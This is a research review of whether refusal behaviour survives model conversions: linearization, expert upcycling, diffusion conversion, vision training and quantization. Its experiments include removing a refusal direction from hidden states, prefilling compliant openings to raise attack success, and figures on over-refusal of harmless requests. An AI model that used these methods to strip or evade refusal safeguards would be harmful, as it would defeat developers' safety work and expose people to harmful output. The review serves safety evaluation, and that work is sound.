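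For question $i$ and rotation $r$, let $\hat y_{i,r}$ be the letter with the highest probability and $y^*_{i,r}$ the correct letter. Bao calculated how often the model kept its letter through all four rotations, and how strongly it preferred the correct letter to the best wrong one:

$$\text{stickiness}=\frac{\text{number of questions }i\text{ for which }\hat y_{i,r}\text{ is the same for every }r}{\text{number of questions}}$$

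$$m_{i,r}=\log p(y^*_{i,r})-\max_{y\ne y^*_{i,r}}\log p(y)$$

The student chose "A" 81 percent of the time and kept the same letter through all four rotations on 106 of the 161 questions. Bao then trained it for another 1,000 steps on multiple-choice questions that the original model answered correctly in every rotation, along with questions about poetry and translation. The loss was computed only on the answers, and the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters.

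| Measure | Original | After distillation | After format training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval score (%) | 50.6 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| Correct in the rotation test (%) | 66.5 | 36.2 | 53.7 |
| Average preference for the correct letter (nats) | 0.995 | −0.117 | 0.233 |
| Share of "A" answers (%) | not reported | 81.1 | 58.5 |
| Same letter in all four rotations | not reported | 106 of 161 | 47 of 161 |
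| KL divergence from the original on general text | 0 | 0.160 | 0.196 |

This short training recovered 57 percent of the C-Eval points lost in the conversion. So much recovery from so few examples suggests that the student still had much of the knowledge but could not connect it to the right letter. The recovery does not show that all the knowledge survived. The student still chose "A" far too often, and Bao did not test whether it could rank the answers without letters. The result also comes from one model and one training run, and Bao used C-Eval repeatedly to decide which version to keep. The KL divergence rose during the repair, so the student's predictions on general text moved further from the original's even as its exam score improved.

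Refusal might fail similarly. It depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, as does the choice of a letter, and general web text contains few examples of either. A converted model might still recognise a harmful request but have lost the link between recognising it and refusing. Cao and colleagues saw this pattern after ordinary fine-tuning. If linearization has the same effect, a small number of safety examples might restore much of the lost refusal. Bao's experiment cannot confirm this because it did not use a safety-trained model.

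Bao says that "persona alignment" survives conversion, but the persona was added afterwards. Bao converted and repaired Qwen3-0.6B-Base, then trained it to act as an assistant called Qingyi. Because Qwen3-0.6B-Base is a base model, it had no earlier safety training to preserve or lose. The C-Eval score barely changed, from 41.3 to 41.8 percent, so the converted model could learn a persona without losing the ability it had regained. Bao also lists unstable refusal among the finished model's limitations but doesn't give a refusal rate.

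### Good scores from a model that writes badly

Kostelec and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, which Goldstein and colleagues had made from the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers often score a multiple-choice question by giving the model each possible answer and checking which one it considers most probable. The model writes nothing. Kostelec and colleagues compared the published scores from this method with their own tests, in which the model had to write its answer:

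| Test | Original, probability scoring | Converted, probability scoring | Original, written answers | Converted, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easy | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| Science questions, hard | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |

The average gap between the original and the converted model was 0.2 points with probability scoring and 20.8 points with written answers. Scores fell from 90.2 to 17.4 on school mathematics problems, which require several steps of written reasoning, and from 71.4 to 46.6 on following precise instructions.

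In probability scoring, the model makes only one comparison between texts that someone else wrote. When it writes an answer, every token becomes part of the text it reads next, so small errors can accumulate. It also has to give the answer in a form the scoring program recognises, which may explain some of the gap. Bao's student failed even under probability scoring, so that method can reveal damage, but it can also miss a great deal of it.

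Probability scores also understated the effect of a design choice. Kostelec and colleagues converted Qwen3-0.6B and compared freezing the remaining attention layers during instruction training with letting them change. Freezing them improved written answers by an average of 5.2 points but probability scores by only 0.4. An engineer who used only probability scores might have thought the choice unimportant and let training alter attention layers that came unchanged from the original model.

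A model refuses in the text it generates, so high scores on probability-based tests are very little evidence that it will refuse. Poor text generation can also lower the attack success rate without making the model safer. QRWKV6-7B-Instruct's results on instruction following and mathematics make this a practical concern.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap in writing. Hauzenberger and colleagues' converted chat models reached 87 and 90 percent of their originals' scores on following precise instructions and slightly exceeded them in chat quality, as judged by GPT-5.1. On their hardest science test, however, both models reached only about 60 percent of the original score. A converted model can therefore seem capable overall while one skill falls well behind. Refusal was not among the skills the specialists trained for.

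### Refusal without attention

Linearization would be more worrying if refusal depended on attention itself. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested this in four kinds of architecture: two transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), a Mamba model without attention (Falcon-Mamba-7B), a model with another kind of recurrent state (RWKV-6), and a hybrid of Mamba layers and attention (Zamba2-7B). RWKV-6 belongs to the architecture family used in Goldstein and colleagues' conversions.

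Two separately trained models can encode the same distinction in different coordinates. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore gave both models the same prompts and looked for a rotation that lined up their hidden states:

$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\|RX_s-X_t\|_F$$

The matrices $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the hidden states of the source and target models. A rotation turns a set of points without stretching or reshaping it, so if a probe that detects harmful requests in one model also works in the other after a rotation, the two models must arrange those requests similarly.

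Probes carried from either transformer into Falcon-Mamba scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one about 95 percent of the time, averaged over eight types of harm that the researchers left out of training in turn. Probes fitted directly on Falcon-Mamba did equally well. On the hardest type, the carried probe ranked the harmful request higher 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the model's own probe. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the carried probe did worse than chance, which is good evidence that the match was real.

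They also tested whether the shared pattern affects behaviour. In a transformer, the average difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless requests gives a direction closely tied to refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan carried this direction from Llama into the other models and suppressed it there. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered:

| Model and location | Unchanged | Refusal direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
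|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |

The results for Falcon-Mamba and Zamba2's Mamba layers are strong evidence that refusal can work through much the same internal pattern without attention. The effect in Zamba2's attention layers was too small to be conclusive. In RWKV-6, suppressing a random direction made the model answer almost a third of the harmful requests, so the specific role of the refusal direction is less clear. The model's refusal may be easy to disrupt, which would matter for conversions to similar layers, but the study covered only one RWKV-6 model.

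These findings make it unlikely that linear-time layers are inherently unable to support refusal. If a converted model stops refusing, the more likely cause is that the conversion did not reproduce the behaviour. Conversion also has an advantage over training two models separately, because the student keeps many of the original's weights and is trained to match its hidden states. However, the study compared models that had each been trained separately. It did not measure one model before and after a change of architecture, so it does not show how much refusal such a change preserves.

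Where labelled examples were scarce, a detector carried from Llama to Falcon-Mamba caught 74.2 percent of harmful requests of a type not in its training data, compared with 62.8 percent for a detector trained on the same few examples in Falcon-Mamba alone. Both raised false alarms on 5 percent of harmless requests. This suggests that a developer could carry a detector from an original model into its converted version to check whether the new model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it no longer refuses the harmful ones.

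### The missing before-and-after test

No published study appears to have measured refusal in the same safety-trained model before and after linearization. The main results in the conversion papers cover knowledge, reasoning, code, chat quality and long texts. The gap is surprising because a basic version of the experiment needs no new training. Goldstein and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues have released converted models, and the originals are public too.

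| Converted models | Originals | Full attention layers kept | Training text after layer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, QRWKV7-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | Web text |
| QRWKV6-32B-Instruct, QRWKV6-72B-Instruct | The 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct | None | Web text |
| HypeNet-2B, 5B and 9B | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | 25% | Web text |
| Mamba-Llama3, Mamba2-Llama3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50%, 25% or 12.5%, and none in one Mamba2 version | Chat, instructions and preferences |
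| xLSTM-Llama3.1-8B-IT, xLSTM-Qwen2.5-7B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None, but every layer can attend to the latest 512 tokens | Mathematics, science, code and chat |

Wang and colleagues did not match layers separately, so the last column gives all their training text.

Researchers could start by giving each original model and its converted version the same harmful requests, along with harmless requests that look harmful. Both models should have the same instructions and text-generation settings. As in any refusal test, the researchers need to use a few hundred harmful requests, label unusable text separately, have people check a sample, and count the requests that the original refused but the converted version answered.

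Several of these models allow useful comparisons. Wang and colleagues' Llama-3 series includes versions with different shares of attention, so testing them could show whether refusal falls as more attention layers are replaced. Two teams converted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one training on web text and the other partly on chat. If only the web-text version lost its refusals, the training data would be a plausible cause, though the two versions also use different linear layers.

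Finding the cause would require new conversions with controls. Giving the unconverted original the same training works as a control when the training uses ordinary text or instructions, but not when it is pure distillation. The original would be imitating itself, so the KL loss would already be zero and the weights would not change. A better control would be to take a copy of the original, reset the attention layers that the conversion replaces, keep them as ordinary attention, and train the copy with the same matching and distillation. If the copy lost as much refusal as the linear version, the damage would come from replacing and retraining layers, whatever their type. If it lost less, the linear layers would be part of the problem.

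Another version of the conversion should add harmful requests and the original model's refusals to the distillation data. This would test whether the student can learn to refuse from relevant examples. Researchers should measure refusal after distillation and again after instruction training, and repeat each run with several random seeds to allow for chance. These runs are feasible, since Goldstein and colleagues' full conversion of a 7-billion-parameter model took about seven hours on eight processors.

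The tests should include long conversations as well as single requests. Developers often put safety instructions at the start of a conversation, and a linear layer has to preserve them in a fixed-size state while thousands more tokens arrive. Kostelec and colleagues' hybrid kept only 58 percent of the original model's accuracy on a set of long-text tasks. A converted model might therefore reliably refuse a short harmful request but stop following an instruction it received 30,000 tokens earlier. Standard refusal tests use short prompts, so they would miss this failure.

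Conversions that use only web text seem likely to weaken refusal, because such text rarely shows a model refusing and QRWKV6-7B-Instruct followed instructions badly. No one has measured the size of this loss, so a company that deploys a linearized chat model has no good reason to assume that it refuses as often as the original.

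## Mixture-of-experts, diffusion and vision conversions

Linearization lacks a before-and-after test of refusal, and conversion to diffusion appears to lack one too. Researchers have run this test for chat models that learn to read images, and they found a large loss of refusal. They have also run it for mixtures of experts, on models they were trying to make safer.

### Copying a layer into several experts

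Engineers turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a step known as upcycling, to give it more parameters without using all of them for every token. Exact copies preserve the output if the router's weights sum to one. For a feed-forward part $F$ and two copies, $E_1$ and $E_2$, with weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, the output for an input $x$ is

$$y=p_1E_1(x)+p_2E_2(x)=(p_1+p_2)F(x)=F(x)$$

If one of the numbers in $F(x)$ is 4 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the experts contribute 2.8 and 1.2, which add up to 4. The next layer receives the same input, so the model refuses the same requests as before. But if the router spreads its weights over four experts and uses only the top two, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the result is 2.8 unless the router rescales those two weights to sum to one.

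Engineers often give up this equivalence before training begins. While the copies are identical, the router's choices make no difference to the output, so the router can't learn from the prediction loss. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Marco-MoE* that identical copies do not specialise easily. They cut each feed-forward part of Qwen3-0.6B-Base into slices, made many experts from the slices, and reset some of each expert's weights to random values. This produced models with 8 and 17.3 billion parameters, which they trained on about 5 trillion tokens. Because they started from a base model, there was no safety training to lose.

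Upcycling a chat model and then training it on general data probably carries the same risk as any other fine-tuning. The mixture-of-experts model in Cao and colleagues' study also lost some of its refusals after training on harmless data. Researchers could test whether upcycling adds to this risk more easily than they could for linearization. If the experts start as exact copies, the upcycled model initially gives the same outputs as the original, so researchers could train both in the same way and compare how much refusal each loses.

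### Experts added for safety

*UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used upcycling to strengthen refusal. They fitted a linear probe to each layer of a model and chose the three layers whose hidden states best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In each of these layers, they kept the original feed-forward part and added three copies as safety experts. The router picks two of the four and rescales their routing weights to sum to one.

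The safety experts and the router first train on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, while the router does not use the original part. Then only the router trains, on the same 1,000 requests and 915 harmless ones, with a loss that favors sending harmful requests to the safety experts and harmless requests to the original part.

GPT-4o rated the answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and Sun and colleagues counted every answer below 5 as safe. The first three columns of figures give the average percentage of safe answers across four tests. The last two give the percentage of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model accepted.

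| Model | Safe answers, original | After ordinary fine-tuning | With UpSafe | Harmless requests accepted, original | With UpSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 | 87.6 | 91.6 | 96.4 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8 | 84.3 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.9 | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 86.4 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.7 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 82.8 |
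| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.2 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 86.4 |

Most of the gain came from the safety data. Averaged over the six models, UpSafe raised the share of safe answers from 70 to 91 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 87 percent. Upcycled models that learned everything in a single stage also averaged 87 percent, so the extra experts helped only when combined with two-stage training. Scores on general ability stayed about the same or improved, but five of the six models refused more harmless requests. The scoring was lenient because it counted answers rated 4 as safe.

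UpSafe includes a setting that shifts the router towards the safety experts or towards the original part. When it is set to zero, the model behaves like the original. Users of open weights control this setting, so they decide whether the added safety applies.

Sun and colleagues measured safety in the same models before conversion and after training. Their results show that an upcycled model can become safer if its training teaches safety. The results don't show what happens when engineers upcycle a chat model to improve its abilities, using data with few refusals.

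### Filling in text in any order

A masked diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks. At each step it predicts every blank, fills in the predictions with the highest confidence, and leaves the rest blank. This can be much faster than writing one token at a time. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that starts from random tokens instead of blanks and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on one processor. The model it came from, a chat version of Gemma 4, produces about 300.

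Engineers convert a left-to-right model into a diffusion model by letting each position in the answer attend to the text on both sides, then training the model to restore partly masked text. The attention change alters the model's outputs before training changes any weights. DiffusionGemma could not generate text by diffusion until it had some training, so a refusal test immediately after the attention change would have been meaningless.

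Two recent methods try to keep more of the original. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, added a penalty that pulls the hidden states in every layer towards those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\text{average over layers and positions of }\bigl(1-\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero when the two hidden states point in the same direction. After the same number of training steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty solved 40.5 percent of a set of coding problems within ten attempts, versus 31.1 percent without it. The penalty might also protect the hidden states that refusal depends on, but Peng and colleagues trained on a code-focused dataset and tested only code.

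*BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) left all the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. It converted four chat models this way, each in three to four hours on a single processor. The models' behaviour can still change, because the new attention pattern alters the hidden states. On nine ability tests, the average score fell from 58.8 to 48.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.6 to 49.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. *BYOD* compared each converted model with its original on ability but not on refusal. Part of the training data came from Alpaca, which weakened refusal in earlier fine-tuning experiments.

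There is also a reason to expect trouble from the new way of writing. If safety training mainly affects an answer's opening words, it works best when the model writes those words first. Suppose a diffusion model fills one position at a time, in the order $\sigma(1),\sigma(2),\dots,\sigma(n)$. The probability that it writes a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ in that order is

$$p(h\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p\bigl(h_{\sigma(k)}\mid x,h_{\sigma(1)},\dots,h_{\sigma(k-1)}\bigr)$$

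A model that writes left to right fills position 1 first ($\sigma(1)=1$), so giving a harmful opening a low probability also makes the harmful text that would follow it unlikely. A model that fills position 40 first chooses its opening when part of the answer is already in place, a situation that left-to-right safety training never covered.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined refusals in two diffusion models. LLaDA was trained as a diffusion model from the start, while Dream began with the weights of the left-to-right model Qwen2.5. In both, typical refusal words appeared within the first 8 percent of the steps and near the start of the answer. To separate the effects of timing and position, the researchers took versions without safety training and placed a refusal sentence at different points in the blank answer. In LLaDA, a refusal at the beginning cut the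 attack success rate from 86 to 8 percent, and one three-quarters of the way through cut it to 42 percent. Text placed early in the process therefore affects the outcome at any position, but most strongly at the beginning of the answer. In the safety-trained versions, an early phrase of agreement raised the attack success rate.

Even when these models gave a harmful answer, they had usually come close to refusing. A refusal word was the top prediction at some point in 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model settled on one in only 4 percent. Refusal words remained the top prediction for about 21 steps in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones.

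### A defence for any position

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) designed safety training that does not depend on the opening of the answer. They masked a random share of the tokens in harmful answers and trained the model to put an end-of-text token in every blank. For safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, they trained it to restore the original words. The masked share varied from almost nothing to almost everything, so the model was trained to stop harmful answers at every stage of writing. The training used 30,000 examples.

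The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. The average covers plain requests and four kinds of attack. The last column gives the rate for the most effective attack, which supplies parts of the harmful answer in advance.

| Model | Plain harmful requests (%) | Average of five tests (%) | Most effective attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6 → 2.1 | 60.2 → 6.8 | 82.9 → 1.3 |
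| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7 → 5.0 | 58.4 → 9.1 | 82.7 → 3.5 |
| Dream | 0.2 → 0.0 | 40.2 → 2.8 | 84.4 → 0.0 |

Training the models on ordinary refusals helped much less, leaving the averages between 36 and 52 percent. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and code stayed within about 2 points of the originals or improved. Jeung and colleagues report no refusals on a standard set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Results were mixed on a harder set of 70 long prompts of this kind, where LLaDA's acceptance rate fell from 55.7 to 47.1 percent and LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7 to 54.3 percent. Dream accepted only about 14 percent even before the training.

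One of their comparison runs is more relevant to conversions, because converting a model to diffusion requires a good deal of training. Fine-tuning only on examples labelled safe raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0.2 to 31.5 percent for Dream and from 14.6 to 44.0 percent for LLaDA. Diffusion models can therefore lose refusal through apparently safe training, just as left-to-right models do.

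Jeung and colleagues measured safety before and after adding their defence, but did not measure how conversion changed it. Dream rarely complied with plain harmful requests, which shows that a converted model can refuse well. However, it had instruction training after its conversion, which may explain its refusals.

DiffusionGemma offers a better test, because it started from a finished chat model and can still write from left to right. On a mathematics competition, Gemma 4 scored 88.3 percent, while DiffusionGemma scored 84.2 percent writing from left to right and 69.1 percent using diffusion. The changed weights therefore account for about 4 points of the loss and the switch to diffusion for about 15. Researchers could separate the causes of a loss of refusal in the same way, by giving the same harmful requests to Gemma 4 and to DiffusionGemma in both modes. The model card, Google's *diffusiongemma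 26B A4B it*, states that DiffusionGemma is much safer than the older Gemma 3 and rarely refuses without reason, but it gives no figures and no direct safety comparison with Gemma 4. The page shows almost 2 million downloads in a month.

Such a comparison would need a judge that reads the whole answer. For one set of LLaDA answers to unsafe prompts, *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 53.5 percent when a program looked for standard opening phrases and 97.5 percent when a judge model read the answers.

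### Learning to read images

A vision encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors, which a language model can process alongside the words of a request. Adding an encoder alone does not affect requests without pictures, because the language model's weights stay the same. Engineers usually then train the language model too, which improves its use of images but can also change how it answers text.

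In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the chat model Llama-2-Chat-7B before and after vision-language adaptation. They trained it on two public image-text datasets after removing everything that automatic classifiers marked as unsafe.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text requests answered, SorryBench | 6.5 | 26.2 |
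| Harmful text requests answered, WildJailbreak | 10.9 | 58.1 |
| Harmful requests with images answered | not possible | 96.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 68.0 | 19.6 |

Lee and colleagues' combined figure for harmful answers to text requests rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent, but it depends mostly on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests. The original model also refused two-thirds of the harmless requests, so part of the change was a loss of excessive caution. The increase in harmful answers is still large, and the model's general language abilities hardly changed.

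To find the cause, Lee and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after training. The states changed considerably in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusal, but they changed even more in later layers. Freezing layers 6 to 14 during training reduced the loss of safety, mainly for text requests, and helped more than freezing other layers. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of hidden states, and it suggests that the damage came from changes to the language model's own weights.

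Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to vision adaptation itself, since they had filtered the data. But training on harmless text alone can weaken refusal, as it did for the same model in Qi and colleagues' 2023 tests. To separate the effect of images from that of further training, researchers would need to train a second copy on a similar amount of text without images.

Repairing the damage involved a trade-off. When Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples with images into the training, the model answered only 3.1 percent of harmful requests with images but still answered 44.8 percent of those in text. Safety training afterwards reduced both rates to 0.7 percent, but the model then refused 73.2 percent of harmless requests, and its score on one of three image tests fell from 61 to 2. The best compromise was to average the weights of this safety-trained model with those of a more capable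 one, in a ratio of 4 to 6. The merged model was about as safe as the safety-trained model and kept most of the more capable model's skill with images. Lee and colleagues chose the ratio by its scores on the same kinds of tests, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Newer vision models have related problems. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary questions about images with requests to point to something in them. On one test, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 78.0 percent for questions but 9.7 percent for pointing. Further safety training raised these rates to 92.9 and 96.5 percent. The paper also cites a case in which the safety dataset that Lee and colleagues used raised a newer model's refusal of harmless requests from 21 to 95 percent. These experiments began with finished vision models, so they do not show how much refusal the underlying language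 models lost when they were trained to process images.

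## Quantization

Quantization often involves no further training, so researchers can attribute a change in refusal to the rounding itself. They can also test for such a change with little hardware. Kaya's experiments on 4-bit models, for example, ran on one desktop-class processor. Tests comparing models before and after quantization have produced conflicting results, partly because "4-bit" covers many ways of rounding.

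### Rounding to a grid

To store a group of numbers in $b$ bits, the software finds the smallest and largest, divides the distance between them into $2^b-1$ equal steps, and rounds each number to the nearest step:

$$s=\frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2^b-1},\qquad q=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}+z\right),\qquad \hat x=(q-z)\,s$$

The scale factor $s$ is the size of a step, $z$ is the whole number that represents zero, $q$ is the whole number stored in the file, and $\hat x$ is the value the model then uses. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.6 to 0.9 and includes 0.27. At 4 bits, $s$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 6, so $q$ is 9 and the weight becomes 0.3.

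| Bits | Values on the grid | Step | 0.27 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.214 | 0.214 | −0.056 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.230 |

One extreme value can make rounding coarser for a whole group. If the same group also contained a weight of 9, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.64 and 0.27 would round to 0. Software therefore gives each small group its own scale factor. Storing these factors raises the average from 4 bits per weight to 4.5 with groups of 64 weights, and to 5 with groups of 32.

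A layer multiplies each weight by an input, so a rounding error changes the output more when the input is large. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which weights matter most, then use that information to choose the rounded values. The sample is usually ordinary prose or code, so the process does not specifically protect refusal.

Quantizing the weights changes the model file once, before anyone uses it. Quantizing the key-value cache leaves the weights unchanged and rounds the keys and values that the model computes as it reads a conversation. A company can turn this on in its server settings, so a model with exactly the developer's weights may still refuse less often.

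### Close calls

Before each token, the model gives every candidate a raw score, and in most of these tests it simply takes the highest. Suppose that after a harmful request the best opening for a refusal scores $m$ more than the best opening for an answer. If rounding changes the two scores by $\delta_r$ and $\delta_a$, the model starts to answer when

$$\delta_a-\delta_r>m$$

If rounding raises the score for answering by 0.2 and lowers the score for refusing by 0.1, it overturns a refusal that leads by 0.25 but not one that leads by 3. The rest of the reply tends to follow from its opening, so one early change can change the whole reply. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a reply, even the 8-bit copies matched the original's completion word for word in only 7 to 35 percent of cases.

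Quantization can flip a reply when the model is close to the line between refusing and answering, but this doesn't determine whether the model will refuse less overall. Errors with no consistent direction can turn answers into refusals as well as refusals into answers, so the refusal rate stays about the same if similar numbers of requests lie just on either side of that line. A model that refuses nearly every request has few answers to turn into refusals, so even random errors would tend to lower its refusal rate.

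### Rounding error compared with random noise

Kaya's November 2026 study tested whether 4-bit rounding affects refusal because of the size of the rounding error or because of its particular pattern. If size were the cause, any equally large disturbance would have a similar effect. The study covered three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

In one test, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. Refusal is weakest in this situation, so damage should be easiest to detect. The rate rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent for the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B and did not change significantly for the others. In a second test, the models wrote their own replies to 400 prompts designed to get around refusals. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of these prompts, compared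 with 45.0 percent for the original, and neither Qwen model changed significantly. The 8-bit copies showed no significant change in either test.

Llama-3.2-3B had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of harmless requests written in the same style rose from 9.5 to 15.2 percent.

To separate pattern from size, Kaya calculated the rounding error $E$ for each weight matrix $W$ and built altered models with errors of the same overall size. One reversed the error, giving $W-E$. Three shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with random noise. Two further models used half and double the real error. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points:

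| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Error shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Kaya concludes that the effect depends on the specific rounding error. For both models, the effect averaged close to zero across the six shuffled and random versions of the error. Reversing the error reversed the direction of the estimated effect, although neither reversed result was significant by itself. The effect also grew almost in proportion to the size of the error.

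Random errors also changed how often the model complied. One shuffled version of Llama-3.2-3B complied 7.3 points less often than the original, and one version with random noise complied 6.5 points more often. Quantization could be another disturbance of this kind, with an effect in an unpredictable direction. If so, the real error would still have the most extreme effect of the seven in its direction one time in seven by chance, and Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real copy had already shifted. The experiment is strong evidence that the size of an error does not determine its effect, but weaker evidence that rounding affects refusal more than noise does.

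The size of the shift in Qwen2.5-3B is also uncertain. It was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels (confidence interval 6 to 33) and 6.2 points by the automatic judge's. The two sets of labels differed mainly on replies that reached the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count these as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it.

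Other 4-bit methods produce different errors, and their effects varied. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate by 4.8 points but did not shift Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M, a format from the program llama.cpp, shifted neither model's rate. MXFP4, a floating-point format, left Qwen2.5-3B's rate unchanged but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 16 points.

### Quality as a poor guide to safety

Kaya's results suggest that publishers can't rely on their usual quality checks to catch a loss of refusal, which can occur without a noticeable loss of quality. Applying half the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B increased its average loss on reference text by only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for a standard check to detect, but changed compliance by 5.8 points.

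*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether quality scores can stand in for safety scores, using 51 combinations of model and format. These covered six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, seven levels of llama.cpp's GGUF format, and 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The quality scores measured how coherent the models' texts were and how closely they matched reference texts. For every pairing of a quality score with a safety score, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others, so a rule that worked for one model would mislead for another.

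Kadadekar then looked for copies whose quality had fallen by no more than 2 points while their refusal rate had fallen by at least 10. There were nine, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Some examples:

| Model and format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
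| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K (about 2 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Rounding is unlikely to make a model write better, so the 8-point gains suggest that the quality score is unreliable. The refusal figures also depend on how refusals are counted. By the main automatic judge's count, they changed by at most 51.4 points for any GPTQ copy and 8.2 points for any copy at the 3-bit GGUF level, so the one case among the nine at that level would miss the 10-point threshold. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses are too big for such differences to matter.

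A test of safety knowledge can overstate how much quantization weakens a model's refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that quantizing Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions from 76.5 to 34.7 percent. On a set of requests that models should refuse, however, harmful answers rose only from 6.1 to 6.7 percent.

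Examining a model's internals does not reliably show whether it has lost its refusals either. In all of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, the internal direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same as in the original, even where most refusals had disappeared. Kaya found that rounding moved the models' hidden states along this direction as expected, but it moved them similarly in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

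Kadadekar had more success using the wording of refusals, because copies that refused less also tended to vary their opening phrases more. A score based on this wording flagged all nine cases and one borderline case, and put 23 of the 45 quantized copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar had tuned the score on the same copies. Calculating the score also requires running the model on harmful requests, and anyone who does that can count the refusals directly.

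### Rounding the attention cache

Xu and colleagues left the weights of eleven chat models at full precision and rounded only the cache. The table gives refusal rates for six of them on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests of which the researchers used 320:

| Model | 16 bits (%) | 8 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) | 3 bits (%) | 2 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
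| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 |
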